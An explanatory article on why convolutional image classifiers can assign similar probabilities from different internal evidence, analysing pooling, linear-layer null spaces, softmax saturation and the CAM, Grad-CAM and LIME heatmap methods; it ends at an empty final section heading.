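# Why image classifiers can give similar output probabilities from different internal evidence: the role of the final classification layers

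## What are a classifier's output probabilities, and what is its internal evidence?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list, such as "bicycle", "motorbike" or "pizza". The classifiers discussed here are mostly convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN turns the picture into a grid of learned features, and its last few layers compress that grid into the class probabilities. People usually judge a classifier by how often its most probable class is the right one, but this doesn't show which parts of the picture the probabilities depend on.

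Suppose two classifiers, A and B, both assign a probability of 0.9 to "bicycle" for the same photograph of a bicycle at a roadside. A's score comes mostly from the wheel, while B's comes mostly from the tarmac and the kerb, because the bicycles in B's training pictures nearly always stood on roads. The probabilities alone don't reveal this difference. If the same bicycle were in a kitchen, B's probability would probably fall while A's held. How much, then, does agreement between two models' outputs indicate about whether their evidence agrees? And are the last layers of the network responsible when similar outputs come from different evidence?

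The pair is invented, but there are similar real cases. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) cites a network that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) reports the results of running five well-known networks on one photograph of a bicycle and its rider, from a dataset of vehicles in Bangladesh. EfficientNet-B0 gave its predicted class a probability of 0.924, and its heatmap, which shows the regions that matter for the prediction, was concentrated on the bicycle's frame. ResNet18 gave a probability between 0.823 and 0.963, depending on the numerical precision of its weights, and its heatmap covered both the rider and the frame.

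### From pixels to probabilities

A CNN classifier has two parts. The first, the backbone, runs from the input through the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly one learned pattern is present at each location. Between convolutions, the network applies a simple non-linearity, usually the ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and occasionally a step that shrinks the grid. Stacking layers increases the area of the input that each cell depends on. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) point out in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* that one 3 × 3 filter covers a 3 × 3 patch, two in a row cover 5 × 5, and three cover 7 × 7. By the last layer, each cell depends on a large area of the picture, so a location in the final grid corresponds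 only roughly to a location in the picture.

Everything after the last convolutional layer is the classification head, or head for short. The two common head designs appear in two standard networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, both built for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet benchmark. ResNet-50 is the 50-layer version of the architecture that *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced. VGG-16 is Simonyan and Zisserman's 16-layer network.

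| Stage | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Input picture | 224 × 224 pixels, 3 colours | 224 × 224 pixels, 3 colours |
| Last convolutional layer | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 14 × 14 × 512 |
| Pooling or flattening | average over the grid: 2,048 numbers | max-pool to 7 × 7 × 512, then flatten: 25,088 numbers |
| Hidden fully connected layers | none | 4,096, then 4,096 |
| Logits | 1,000 | 1,000 |

ResNet-50 uses global average pooling, which replaces each of its 2,048 feature maps with the average of that map's 49 values. *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), which used this network, describes the step as reducing 7 × 7 × 2,048 values to 1 × 1 × 2,048. If a map responds to wheels, for example, its average indicates how much "wheel" the picture contains, but not where. A fully connected layer then computes 1,000 class scores, each a weighted sum of all 2,048 averages.

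VGG-16 instead flattens the 7 × 7 × 512 numbers into one long row. In PyTorch, a widely used programming library, *Source code for torchvision.models.vgg* sets the input size of the first fully connected layer to 512 × 7 × 7, or 25,088. Each position in the row has its own weights, so a wheel at the bottom left can affect the output differently from a wheel at the top right. These separate weights make the layer large. It has about 103 million of the network's 138 million parameters, whereas the head of ResNet-50 has about 2 million.

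VGG-16's last convolutional layer produces a 14 × 14 grid, which a final max-pooling step reduces to 7 × 7 by keeping the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Under the definition used here, that step is part of the head.

Both networks end alike. The raw class scores are the logits, written $z_c$ for class $c$, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

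Dividing the softmax formula for one class by the formula for another gives $p_a / p_b = e^{z_a - z_b}$. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, called the logit margin. In a two-class problem, a probability of 0.9 means odds of nine to one and a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. The outputs are positive and sum to one, as probabilities must, but the softmax does not guarantee that a classifier is right on nine out of ten of the pictures to which it assigns 0.9.

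### Spatial evidence

"Internal evidence" needs a definition that someone could compute, and for a network like ResNet-50 there is a natural one. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells in the grid (49 here), $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ for a constant. The logit is a weighted sum of averages, and because both operations are sums, their order does not matter:

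$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = b_c + \sum_{i,j} \left( \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} \right)$$

The bracket on the right is the spatial evidence for class $c$ at cell $(i,j)$. Adding it up over all the cells gives back the logit exactly, apart from the constant. If the grid had only four cells, with evidence 1.5, 0.4, 0.5 and −0.2, the class would score 2.2. The cell with 1.5 would have contributed most of it, and the cell with −0.2 would have counted against the class. (That many different grids add up to 2.2 is where the head comes under suspicion.)

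In VGG-16, by contrast, any division of the logit among locations is an approximation or a convention, because the hidden fully connected layers contain ReLUs, which make each cell's contribution depend on the values in the other cells. Claims about where a network's evidence lies are therefore more certain for some architectures than for others.

### How CAM, Grad-CAM and LIME produce a heatmap

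Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, turned the rearranged sum into a picture. Their class activation map, or CAM, is

$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

which is the spatial evidence up to the constant factor $1/Z$. They stretch the small grid to the size of the photograph and lay it over the top as colour. The map belongs to one class at a time. On a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat part below.

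CAM requires a head made of average pooling and a single linear layer. To apply it to VGG, Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers with a new convolutional layer and average pooling, then retrained the network, which raised its ImageNet error from 31.2% to 33.4%. The increase is modest, but the resulting heatmap describes the rebuilt network, not the original one that an auditor would want to examine.

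Grad-CAM removes the need for surgery. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replace the weights of the final layer by averaged gradients. The gradient $\partial z_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the logit changes when one value in one feature map changes, and any network of this family supplies it. The method averages these rates over the grid to get one weight per feature map, forms the weighted sum and sets the negative values to zero:

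$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\right)$$

With a head like ResNet-50's, every gradient in map $k$ equals $w^c_k / Z$, so Grad-CAM's weights are CAM's weights times a constant, which disappears when the software rescales the map for display. Grad-CAM still differs from CAM because it applies a ReLU, which drops the cells that count against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues added it because they wanted to show only what raises the score. On VGG-16, the weights are what they call a "partial linearization" of the layers above, so the heatmap is an estimate.

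LIME works from outside the network, and needs only the ability to submit pictures and read off probabilities. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it for any kind of classifier, and Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out what the standard software does with an image:

1. It divides the picture into superpixels, patches of similar colour, typically somewhere around a hundred of them.
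2. It makes 1,000 altered copies. In each copy every superpixel has an even chance of being hidden, which means that a flat patch of its own average colour replaces it.
3. It runs the classifier on each copy $i$ and records the probability $y_i$ of the class in question.
4. It gives each copy a weight $\pi_i$ that shrinks as more of the picture disappears. A copy with half its superpixels hidden counts about half as much as the intact picture.
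5. It fits a linear model to the results, with one coefficient per superpixel.

Let $z_i$ be the list of ones and zeros that records which superpixels are visible in copy $i$. The fit, a weighted ridge regression, chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \pi_i \,(y_i - \beta^\top z_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

where the last term, with $\lambda = 1$ by default, discourages large coefficients. The superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually the top five, make up the picture that the user sees. Garreau and Mardaoui also derive what a coefficient comes to when there are many copies and all of them count equally. It is then the average probability with the superpixel visible minus the average probability with it hidden, which is about as plain a meaning as a heatmap value can have.

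CAM and Grad-CAM describe how features in the last grid feed a logit, whereas LIME describes how the final probability responds, through the whole network, when regions of the photograph are removed. Only CAM, on a suitable head, displays spatial evidence as defined above. Grad-CAM and LIME heatmaps indicate that evidence only indirectly and can mislead.

### Three comparisons that look alike

Papers on this subject compare heatmaps in three different ways, sometimes within a few pages of each other, and use the word "disagreement" for all three.

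A researcher can compare how one model classifies different images. Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, trained three networks on chest CT scans. Within each network, they compared the LIME maps of correctly classified and misclassified scans to see whether errors were associated with evidence from outside the lungs. Because each comparison uses a single network, differences between the maps reflect differences between the scans.

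Another kind of comparison uses two models on one image. The models may be separately trained, or one may be an altered copy of the other. Poudel and Veksler also make this kind of comparison, pairing their three separately trained networks on the same scans, with the same superpixels for all three so that the maps line up. Rabbi and colleagues compare networks with their own quantised versions, in which each weight takes up 8 or 4 bits instead of 32. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained small heads on frozen backbones to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. They compared heatmaps both among ten retrained variants of one architecture and between architectures. In an early example, a short companion paper to Grad-CAM, Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) showed people visualisations from AlexNet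 and VGG-16 and asked which network seemed more reliable. They used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so the label was the same in every pair. People favoured VGG-16, which is the more accurate network.

The remaining possibility is to compare two explanation methods on one model and one image. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied such comparisons in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often seen methods disagree about a single prediction. Because the model, image and output are identical, any difference between the two explanation maps comes from the methods, not from a change in the model's evidence.

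The roadside bicycle example compares two models on one image, as does the main question about output agreement. Answering that question requires keeping the image, the class and the explanation method fixed while varying only the model. Comparing classifier A's Grad-CAM map with classifier B's LIME map changes both the model and the explanation method, so either could have caused a difference between the maps.

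### Measuring agreement in outputs

Output agreement between two models, A and B, can mean three things. Label agreement is the share of images on which both models have the same most probable class. Difference in probability is the gap $|p_A - p_B|$ for a given class, on one image or averaged over many. Correlation of probabilities is the Pearson correlation between the two models' probabilities across a set of images.

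Two classifiers can easily be similar by one measure and different by another. In a two-class problem, models that give "bicycle" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 choose the same label despite a difference of 0.48, while probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite labels despite a difference of only 0.02. Correlation is unaffected by a constant shift or positive rescaling, so two models' probabilities can correlate perfectly even if one model's are always 0.2 lower. Correlation can also be high because the task is easy. If both models are confident and nearly always right, their probabilities cluster near 0 and near 1 on the same images, and a correlation close to 1 shows little more than that both have learned the labels.

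### Measuring agreement in heatmaps

Explanation agreement is the similarity of two models' heatmaps for the same image, by some stated measure. Rabbi and colleagues use three common ones.

Pearson correlation treats the heatmaps as two long lists of pixel values, $x$ and $y$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

It runs from −1, where one map is bright exactly where the other is dark, through 0 for no linear relation, to 1.

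Structural similarity (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. It compares the means $\mu$, the variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ of the two maps, with small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ to keep the denominators away from zero:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2}$$

When two maps have the same mean and variance, this measure almost equals the Pearson correlation. Heatmaps rescaled to a common range often nearly meet that condition, so high values on both measures are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

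The top-20% overlap compares only which pixels rank in the most important fifth of each map, ignoring differences in importance among them. It divides the number of pixels in both selections by the number in at least one, a ratio known as intersection over union (IoU). The IoU may be lower than readers expect. It is 0.33 when half of the pixels in each selection are also in the other, and 0.67 when 80% are.

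It also does not start at zero. Suppose two heatmaps have nothing to do with each other, so that each selects a random fifth of the $N$ pixels. A given pixel lands in both selections with probability 0.2 × 0.2, which makes the expected intersection 0.04$N$. The union is 0.2$N$ + 0.2$N$ − 0.04$N$, or 0.36$N$. The overlap expected by chance is therefore

$$\frac{0.04}{0.36} = \frac{0.2}{1.8} \approx 0.11$$

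A reported overlap of 0.14 is barely distinguishable from the overlap between unrelated maps, whereas a Pearson correlation of 0.14 can be compared with zero, the value expected for unrelated maps. By the same reasoning, the expected overlap between unrelated maps at other cut-offs is $q/(2-q)$, where $q$ is the fraction kept. This is about 0.05 for the top 10% and 0.18 for the top 30%.

The figure of 0.11 is an average, and the overlap for a single image can differ from it, particularly with Grad-CAM. A ResNet-50 heatmap has 50,176 pixels, but they come from only 49 numbers, so the top fifth is about ten cells. Two random choices of ten cells out of 49 share four or more roughly one time in ten, and four shared cells give an overlap of 0.25. The average is also better treated as a floor, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Two models that both draw on the middle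 of the picture will overlap more than chance predicts, even if one depends on the wheel and the other on the rider's legs.

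## How can the final layers turn different evidence into the same probability?

The four-cell grid with evidence 1.5, 0.4, 0.5 and −0.2 gave its class a score of 2.2. A grid with 2.2 in one corner and zeros elsewhere gives the same score, and so does a grid with 0.55 in every cell. A classification head is many-to-one, meaning that different inputs can produce the same output. ResNet-50's head takes in 7 × 7 × 2,048 numbers, or 100,352, and returns 1,000 probabilities. VGG-16's head takes in the same number of inputs (14 × 14 × 512). Any continuous function that maps that many independent numbers to 1,000 must give some different inputs the same output.

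The count alone doesn't show whether the discarded differences matter. Average pooling, the linear layer and the softmax all discard more than faint noise, so two models can give equal probabilities from substantially different evidence.

### Pooling and location

The average of feature map $k$, written $a_k$ from here on, is a sum divided by the number of cells, so it does not depend on the order of the cells. Rearranging the 49 cells of ResNet-50's final grid, with each cell keeping its 2,048 values, therefore leaves every $a_k$, logit and probability unchanged. The evidence moves with the cells, so a bright region at the bottom left of a heatmap can move to the top right or break up into scattered spots.

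Changes other than simple rearrangements of cells can also leave the output the same. Each map is averaged separately, so shuffling the wheel map one way and the tarmac map another makes no difference. The individual values can also change, provided that their sum stays the same. A strong response in one place (one cell at 49 and the other 48 at zero) therefore has the same effect on the output as a faint response everywhere (all 49 cells at one). Each map can vary in 49 independent directions, and 48 of them have no effect on its average. Across all the maps in the grid, that makes 98,304 directions that don't affect the output.

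Other kinds of pooling discard different information. Zhou and colleagues also trained GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, with global max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each map. Like an average, a maximum doesn't depend on where the values are in the map. It is also unaffected by the smaller values, so one distinctive part of an object is enough for a high score, whereas an average rises with each further part. The two versions had similar classification errors, 35.0% with average pooling and 35.6% with max pooling. The average-pooling version was somewhat better at locating objects from its heatmaps, with a top-5 localisation error of 43.0% against 45.3%.

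Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, showed that a network with average pooling can distinguish left from right. They placed a small photograph in one cell of an otherwise black 3 × 3, 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 grid and trained a version of ResNet-18 to name the cell, with average pooling as the last operation before the class scores. Accuracy was 100% on all three grids. The backbone had learned to make different channels respond to different positions, so one channel's average was high for a photograph at the top left and another's for a photograph at the bottom right. A second network randomly shuffled the pooled channels before the final linear layer. It named the cell with only 21.4% accuracy on the 7 × 7 grid but recognised the object with 69.9% accuracy, compared with 82.1% for the network without the shuffle.

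This doesn't contradict the shuffling argument. Moving a bicycle within a photograph changes the backbone's input, so different channels may respond. Moving cells within the final grid happens after the backbone has finished and leaves the averages unchanged. So the head doesn't use a value's position in the final grid, although the classifier as a whole may well depend on where things are in the picture.

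### Trading one feature for another

The weights in the sum for each logit, $z_c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k a_k$, determine how much of one feature makes up for a loss of another. If the wheel feature has a weight of 2 and the tarmac feature a weight of 1, a picture with one unit less of wheel and two units more of tarmac gets the same logit.

When there are more features than classes, some changes to the features leave every class score (logit) unchanged. ResNet-50's final weights form a matrix $W$ with 1,000 rows, one per class, and 2,048 columns, one per feature. Adding a vector $d$ to the pooled features changes the logits by $Wd$, so any $d$ with $Wd = 0$ has no effect on them. These vectors make up the null space of $W$. Its dimension is 2,048 minus the rank of $W$, which is the number of linearly independent rows and cannot exceed 1,000. The null space therefore has at least 1,048 dimensions,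 more than half of the feature space's 2,048.

*Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) states that every weight matrix with fewer outputs than inputs has a null space, so this applies beyond ResNet-50. The network cannot distinguish two samples that differ only by a vector in that space. *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse* (2023) reports that networks typically have many more features than classes. ResNet-18 is an exception, with 512 pooled features and the same 1,000 classes, so its linear layer may have no null space beyond zero. If so, different averages always give different logits, and pooling is the only one of the final steps before the softmax that discards information.

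With two classes the freedom is greater still. The probability depends only on the logit margin, and a given margin $m$ puts a single condition on the pooled features:

$$\sum_k (w^1_k - w^2_k)\, a_k = m - (b_1 - b_2)$$

In a space of 2,048 dimensions, the points that give a particular probability form a hyperplane, a flat surface with 2,047 dimensions.

The part of the feature vector that the linear layer discards can differ systematically between kinds of picture, even though the class probabilities do not depend on it. To detect pictures that belong to none of a classifier's classes, *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) splits each pooled feature vector into a component that produces the logits and a component in the null space, which "does not affect classification". A score from earlier work measures what share of the vector's length lies outside the null space. On a network trained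 on ImageNet, this score separated ImageNet pictures from photographs of textures with an AUROC of 95.5%, better than the scores that use only logits. AUROC is the chance that a random picture of one kind scores higher than a random picture of the other, so 50% is guessing. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a related score as using "feature-space information that is lost in the projection to the logits".

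A linear layer can discard a lot of information by itself. *i-RevNet* (2018) describes a network whose backbone is one-to-one, so two different images never produce the same final features. All the information irrelevant to the class therefore reaches the last layer, where a linear projection onto at most 1,000 dimensions can remove it. Fewer dimensions are enough, since accuracy fell significantly only when the features were reduced to about 200 or fewer of their main directions of variation.

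### Common shifts and saturated probabilities

The softmax discards one more dimension. Adding the same amount $s$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $e^s$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_c+s}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+s}} = \frac{e^s e^{z_c}}{e^s\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2 and 0 give a probability of 0.881 for the first class, and so do logits of 12 and 10. The second pair may reflect a large patch of the picture that adds 10 to both logits. This addition doesn't change the probabilities, though it might show up in a heatmap drawn for one class. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, prove that the two-class softmax depends only on the margin, or difference, between the logits, $p_1 = 1/(1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)})$. For $C$ classes there are $C - 1$ independent margins, so 1,000 probabilities contain 999 independent numbers. The table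 gives the number of dimensions that ResNet-50's head discards.

| Step | Numbers in | Numbers out | Dimensions with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 100,352 | 2,048 | 98,304 |
| Linear layer | 2,048 | 1,000 | at least 1,048 |
| Softmax | 1,000 | 1,000, summing to one | 1 |
| Whole head | 100,352 | 1,000, summing to one | at least 99,353 |

The softmax also saturates, so once one class is well ahead, further evidence for it hardly changes its probability. In a two-class problem, raising the margin between the two logits from 2 to 3 lifts the probability from 0.881 to 0.953. Doubling the margin from 6 to 12 lifts it only from 0.9975 to 0.999994. These last two probabilities differ slightly, but both round to 1.00 at two decimal places. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, a margin above about 17 gives exactly 1.

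Because of saturation, two models with similar output probabilities can differ in how much evidence they have, as well as in where it lies. A model with a margin of 12 could lose half its evidence, perhaps all of the evidence from the road, and still output 0.9975. Margins this large do occur. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, shows a photograph that ResNet-18 classified as "axolotl" with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, which requires a lead of more than 34 over all the other classes combined. With a lead that large, changes in the features barely affect the probability. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when Cai computed the gradients from the logit, but not when Cai used the probability, because those gradients had nearly vanished.

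A theorem in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) uses the same effect to show that two models can have nearly equal output probabilities without having similar final features. The construction starts with a network in which each image's features point mostly towards the weight vector of its own class. A second network rearranges the class vectors among their existing positions and moves each image's features along with its class. Each image is still as close to its own class vector as before, but its neighbouring classes are different. Lengthening all the weight vectors in both networks then increases the margins and saturates the softmax, so both networks assign each image's class a probability near 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their outputs, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities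 are, tends to zero. The lengthening doesn't change the features, and for a suitable rearrangement no linear transformation turns one network's features into the other's.

This example is constructed, but Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in practice. Some of the networks they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, performed about equally well with substantially different features. Their result concerns whole feature vectors, not how evidence is distributed across the picture. A smaller example is more useful for that.

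### Two evidence maps with one probability

Suppose that a head decides between "bicycle" and "not bicycle" from two channels on a 2 × 2 grid. Channel one responds to wheels and has a weight of 2 in the logit margin. Channel two responds to tarmac and has a weight of 1. There is no bias. Two models share this head but have different backbones, and both receive the same photograph. Model A's backbone produces a 4 in the top left of the wheel channel and zeros elsewhere. Model B's produces an 8 in the bottom right of the tarmac channel and zeros elsewhere:

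$$A:\; A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\; A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B:\; A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\; A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Pooling gives A averages of 1 and 0, and B averages of 0 and 2. The margins are

$$m_A = 2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 = 2, \qquad m_B = 2 \times 0 + 1 \times 2 = 2$$

and both models report a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.881. To find the evidence at each cell, multiply each channel by its weight, add the channels and divide by the four cells:

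$$E_A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad E_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The maps have no cell in common. Each has a mean of 0.5, so the deviations from the mean are 1.5 in the active cell and −0.5 in the other three. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{2\,(1.5)(-0.5) + 2\,(-0.5)(-0.5)}{3(0.5)^2 + (1.5)^2} = \frac{-1}{3}$$

The outputs agree perfectly, while the evidence comes from opposite corners and from different features. (The value −1/3 depends on the size of the grid. Two maps that each have a single active cell, in different places, have a correlation of −1/(n − 1) on n cells, which is only −0.02 on a 7 × 7 grid. A correlation near zero between two concentrated heatmaps can therefore mean that they don't overlap at all.)

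Any other grid whose averages satisfy $2a_1 + a_2 = 2$ gives the same result, such as one with averages of half a unit of wheel and one unit of tarmac. Infinitely many arrangements of values across the grid produce each such pair of averages.

The same freedom exists in every head made of average pooling and one linear layer. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) includes the ResNets, GoogLeNet and the DenseNets in this group. The spatial evidence in such a head adds up to the logit minus the bias, so the average of the CAM map equals that difference. If two models have equal logits and equal biases, their maps must have the same average but can otherwise differ. One map may have a single peak and the other a gentle slope, or large positive values in one may cancel large negative ones. Software usually rescales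 each heatmap to run from 0 to 1 before displaying it, which removes even the shared average, so the logit no longer determines any property of the displayed picture.

The evidence adds up to the logit in this way, but not to the probability, because the softmax of an average is not the average of the softmaxes. Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues make this point in *CAPE* for the standard head, after adding the bias back to every cell of the map. In model A, the CAM values for the margin are 8, 0, 0 and 0. Converting each into a probability gives about 0.9997, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.62 rather than the model's 0.881. Chowdhury and colleagues call the exact contribution of each region to the probability intractable, and they avoid the problem by training a new output layer whose probability is a sum over regions. This decomposition is cleaner, but it applies to a different output. For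 an existing classifier, a claim that some region supplied "60% of the probability" has no exact meaning, whereas a claim about its share of the logit or the margin does.

### Heads that flatten the maps

A head that flattens the maps, as VGG-16's does, has a separate weight for each feature at each location. In the simplest version, with one linear layer after flattening, the logit is

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_{k,ij}\, A^k_{ij}$$

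and, as Draelos and Carin show, the inner sum is exactly what cell $(i,j)$ contributes. Shuffling the cells now changes the output. In the 2 × 2 example, pooling in effect gave the wheel channel a weight of 0.5 in every cell. Suppose instead that training had produced a weight of 0.5 at the top left and 0.1 at the bottom right, because the wheels in the training pictures were seldom at the bottom right. Moving model A's value of 4 between those corners would lower the margin from 2 to 0.4 and the probability from 0.881 to 0.599.

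But features can still substitute for one another. If the tarmac channel has a weight of 0.25 at the bottom right, model B's value of 8 gives a margin of 2 as before, so A and B again agree despite having evidence in opposite corners. The layer reduces eight numbers to one margin, so seven dimensions have no effect, just as with pooling. At full size, a single linear layer from 100,352 flattened numbers to 1,000 logits has a null space of at least 99,352 dimensions, and pooling followed by ResNet-50's linear layer has the same minimum. The number of classes limits how many dimensions can affect the logits, and the design of the head determines which differences between grids are lost.

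Several of VGG-16's final steps can give the same output for different inputs. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, so that value can move within the block, and the three smaller values can change as long as they stay below it, without changing the pooled output. The first fully connected layer then reduces 25,088 numbers to 4,096, so its null space has at least 20,992 dimensions. The layer's input can move any distance in a null-space direction without changing the output. *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography* (2024) shows that in a fully connected ReLU network, the first layer's null space belongs to the null space of the whole network and in most cases is all of it. The ReLUs between the layers also remove differences, because a hidden unit returns zero for every negative total, whether −0.1 or −50.

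Draelos and Carin proved that their heatmaps mark only locations that contribute to the score when the network ends in a single fully connected layer. They knew of no gradient-based method with this guarantee for arbitrary architectures. Heatmaps for a flattened head with several layers are therefore only estimates of the evidence it used, although such a head is certain to be many-to-one.

### Which grids can a real backbone produce?

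In a real network, the model and the photograph together determine the numbers in the final grid, which the argument so far has treated as free to take any value. Different evidence for the same photograph therefore requires a different backbone or a different head. Training allows such differences because the usual training loss depends only on the output probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss even when no linear transformation relates their features. Experiments are needed to show whether ordinary training does produce models with different evidence and, when it does, whether the head or the backbone is responsible.

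The ReLU that usually precedes the head imposes one restriction by ruling out negative features. In the 2 × 2 example, the equation $2a_1 + a_2 = 2$ describes a line, but only the segment between (1, 0) and (0, 2) has no negative values. Models A and B are at its two ends. If both weights are positive and the margin is zero, every feature must be zero. Weights of opposite sign allow a wider range of features. If tarmac had counted against "bicycle" with a weight of −1, the condition would be $2a_1 - a_2 = 2$. Averages of 1 and 0 satisfy it, as do averages of 11 and 20. The same modest margin can therefore come from a little evidence for the class, or from a lot of evidence for it and nearly as much against it.

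The backbone restricts the features more tightly. Wang and colleagues note that real features are generally assumed to lie near a low-dimensional surface, and the result that about 200 directions sufficed for i-RevNet is consistent with this. Most of ResNet-50's 99,353 dimensions may correspond to feature grids that no photograph would produce. That figure is the number of dimensions the head leaves free, so it doesn't estimate how much two trained models will differ.

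Artificial images, at least, can produce some of the feature changes that leave the output the same. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a classifier remained highly confident about heavily altered images, unlike anything in the training classes, because the alteration changed the features only within the null space. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image in their pixels while still activating the same output unit of a ResNet-50. The images it found differed markedly from the reference but still produced a substantial fraction of the reference's activation. Both experiments change the image and keep the model fixed, so they show that one network can reach similar scores from different internal evidence, but not that two networks use different evidence for the same image.

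Work on partial images comes closer to ordinary photographs. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divides each picture into 7 × 7 patches and searches for small sets of patches that are sufficient for the classifier on their own. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports such a search on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, counting a set as sufficient if it preserved at least 90% of the confidence in the full picture. About 30% of the pictures had more than one sufficient set, even though two sets could share at most one patch. In those pictures, a single network could reach nearly the same confidence from almost entirely separate regions. Two classifiers that had each learned to use only one of these regions, a different one in each case, could presumably also report similar probabilities. Kelly and Chockler (2025) compared several models in *Sufficient, Necessary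 and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* and found that their patterns of sufficient and necessary regions differed. However, a picture with most of its patches hidden is not a natural picture, and a network's response to it depends partly on how the network handles the hidden areas.

### Matching one probability or all of them

If two models agree on the probability of the top class, they meet one condition, and if they agree on all 1,000 probabilities, they meet 999, because the probabilities must sum to 1. ResNet-50's pooled features have 2,048 dimensions, so agreement on the top class leaves 2,047 of them free, and agreement on every class leaves at least 1,049. Agreement on every class is also much rarer. *Logits are predictive of network type* (2022) found that a simple linear classifier could often identify which network had produced a set of 1,000 logits, so networks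 that choose the same label tend to differ in the scores they give the other classes.

The scores for the rejected classes carry a lot of detail about the image. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, trained an image generator to reconstruct a photograph from only the 1,000 logits that a classifier had computed for it. The reconstructions generally preserved colours, textures and backgrounds, but not the precise positions of objects, their left–right orientation or their exact number. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that position and orientation may have been lost because the classifiers' training included shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures. The generator had also learned what photographs usually look like and could fill gaps with plausible guesses, so some details may not have come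 from the logits. Even so, a full set of logits seems to constrain a picture's contents far more than their positions.

Even two models that give identical probabilities for every class on every possible picture can have different internal features. Nielsen and colleagues set out a known theorem that the pooled features of two such models must be the same up to an invertible linear transformation, provided that the features and the class weights vary in enough independent directions. This condition requires more classes than features. With 1,000 classes, ResNet-18 can meet it because it has 512 features, but ResNet-50 cannot because it has 2,048.

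When the theorem applies, it determines the averages but not the grid of values being averaged. For example, if a step added to a ResNet-18 just before pooling rearranged the 49 cells in a fixed order, the network's output would stay the same for every picture, but its CAM maps would be scrambled. LIME uses only the outputs, so it would give the same heatmap for the original and modified networks if it used the same altered copies of the picture.

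## Is the classification head the cause, or do the earlier layers matter more?

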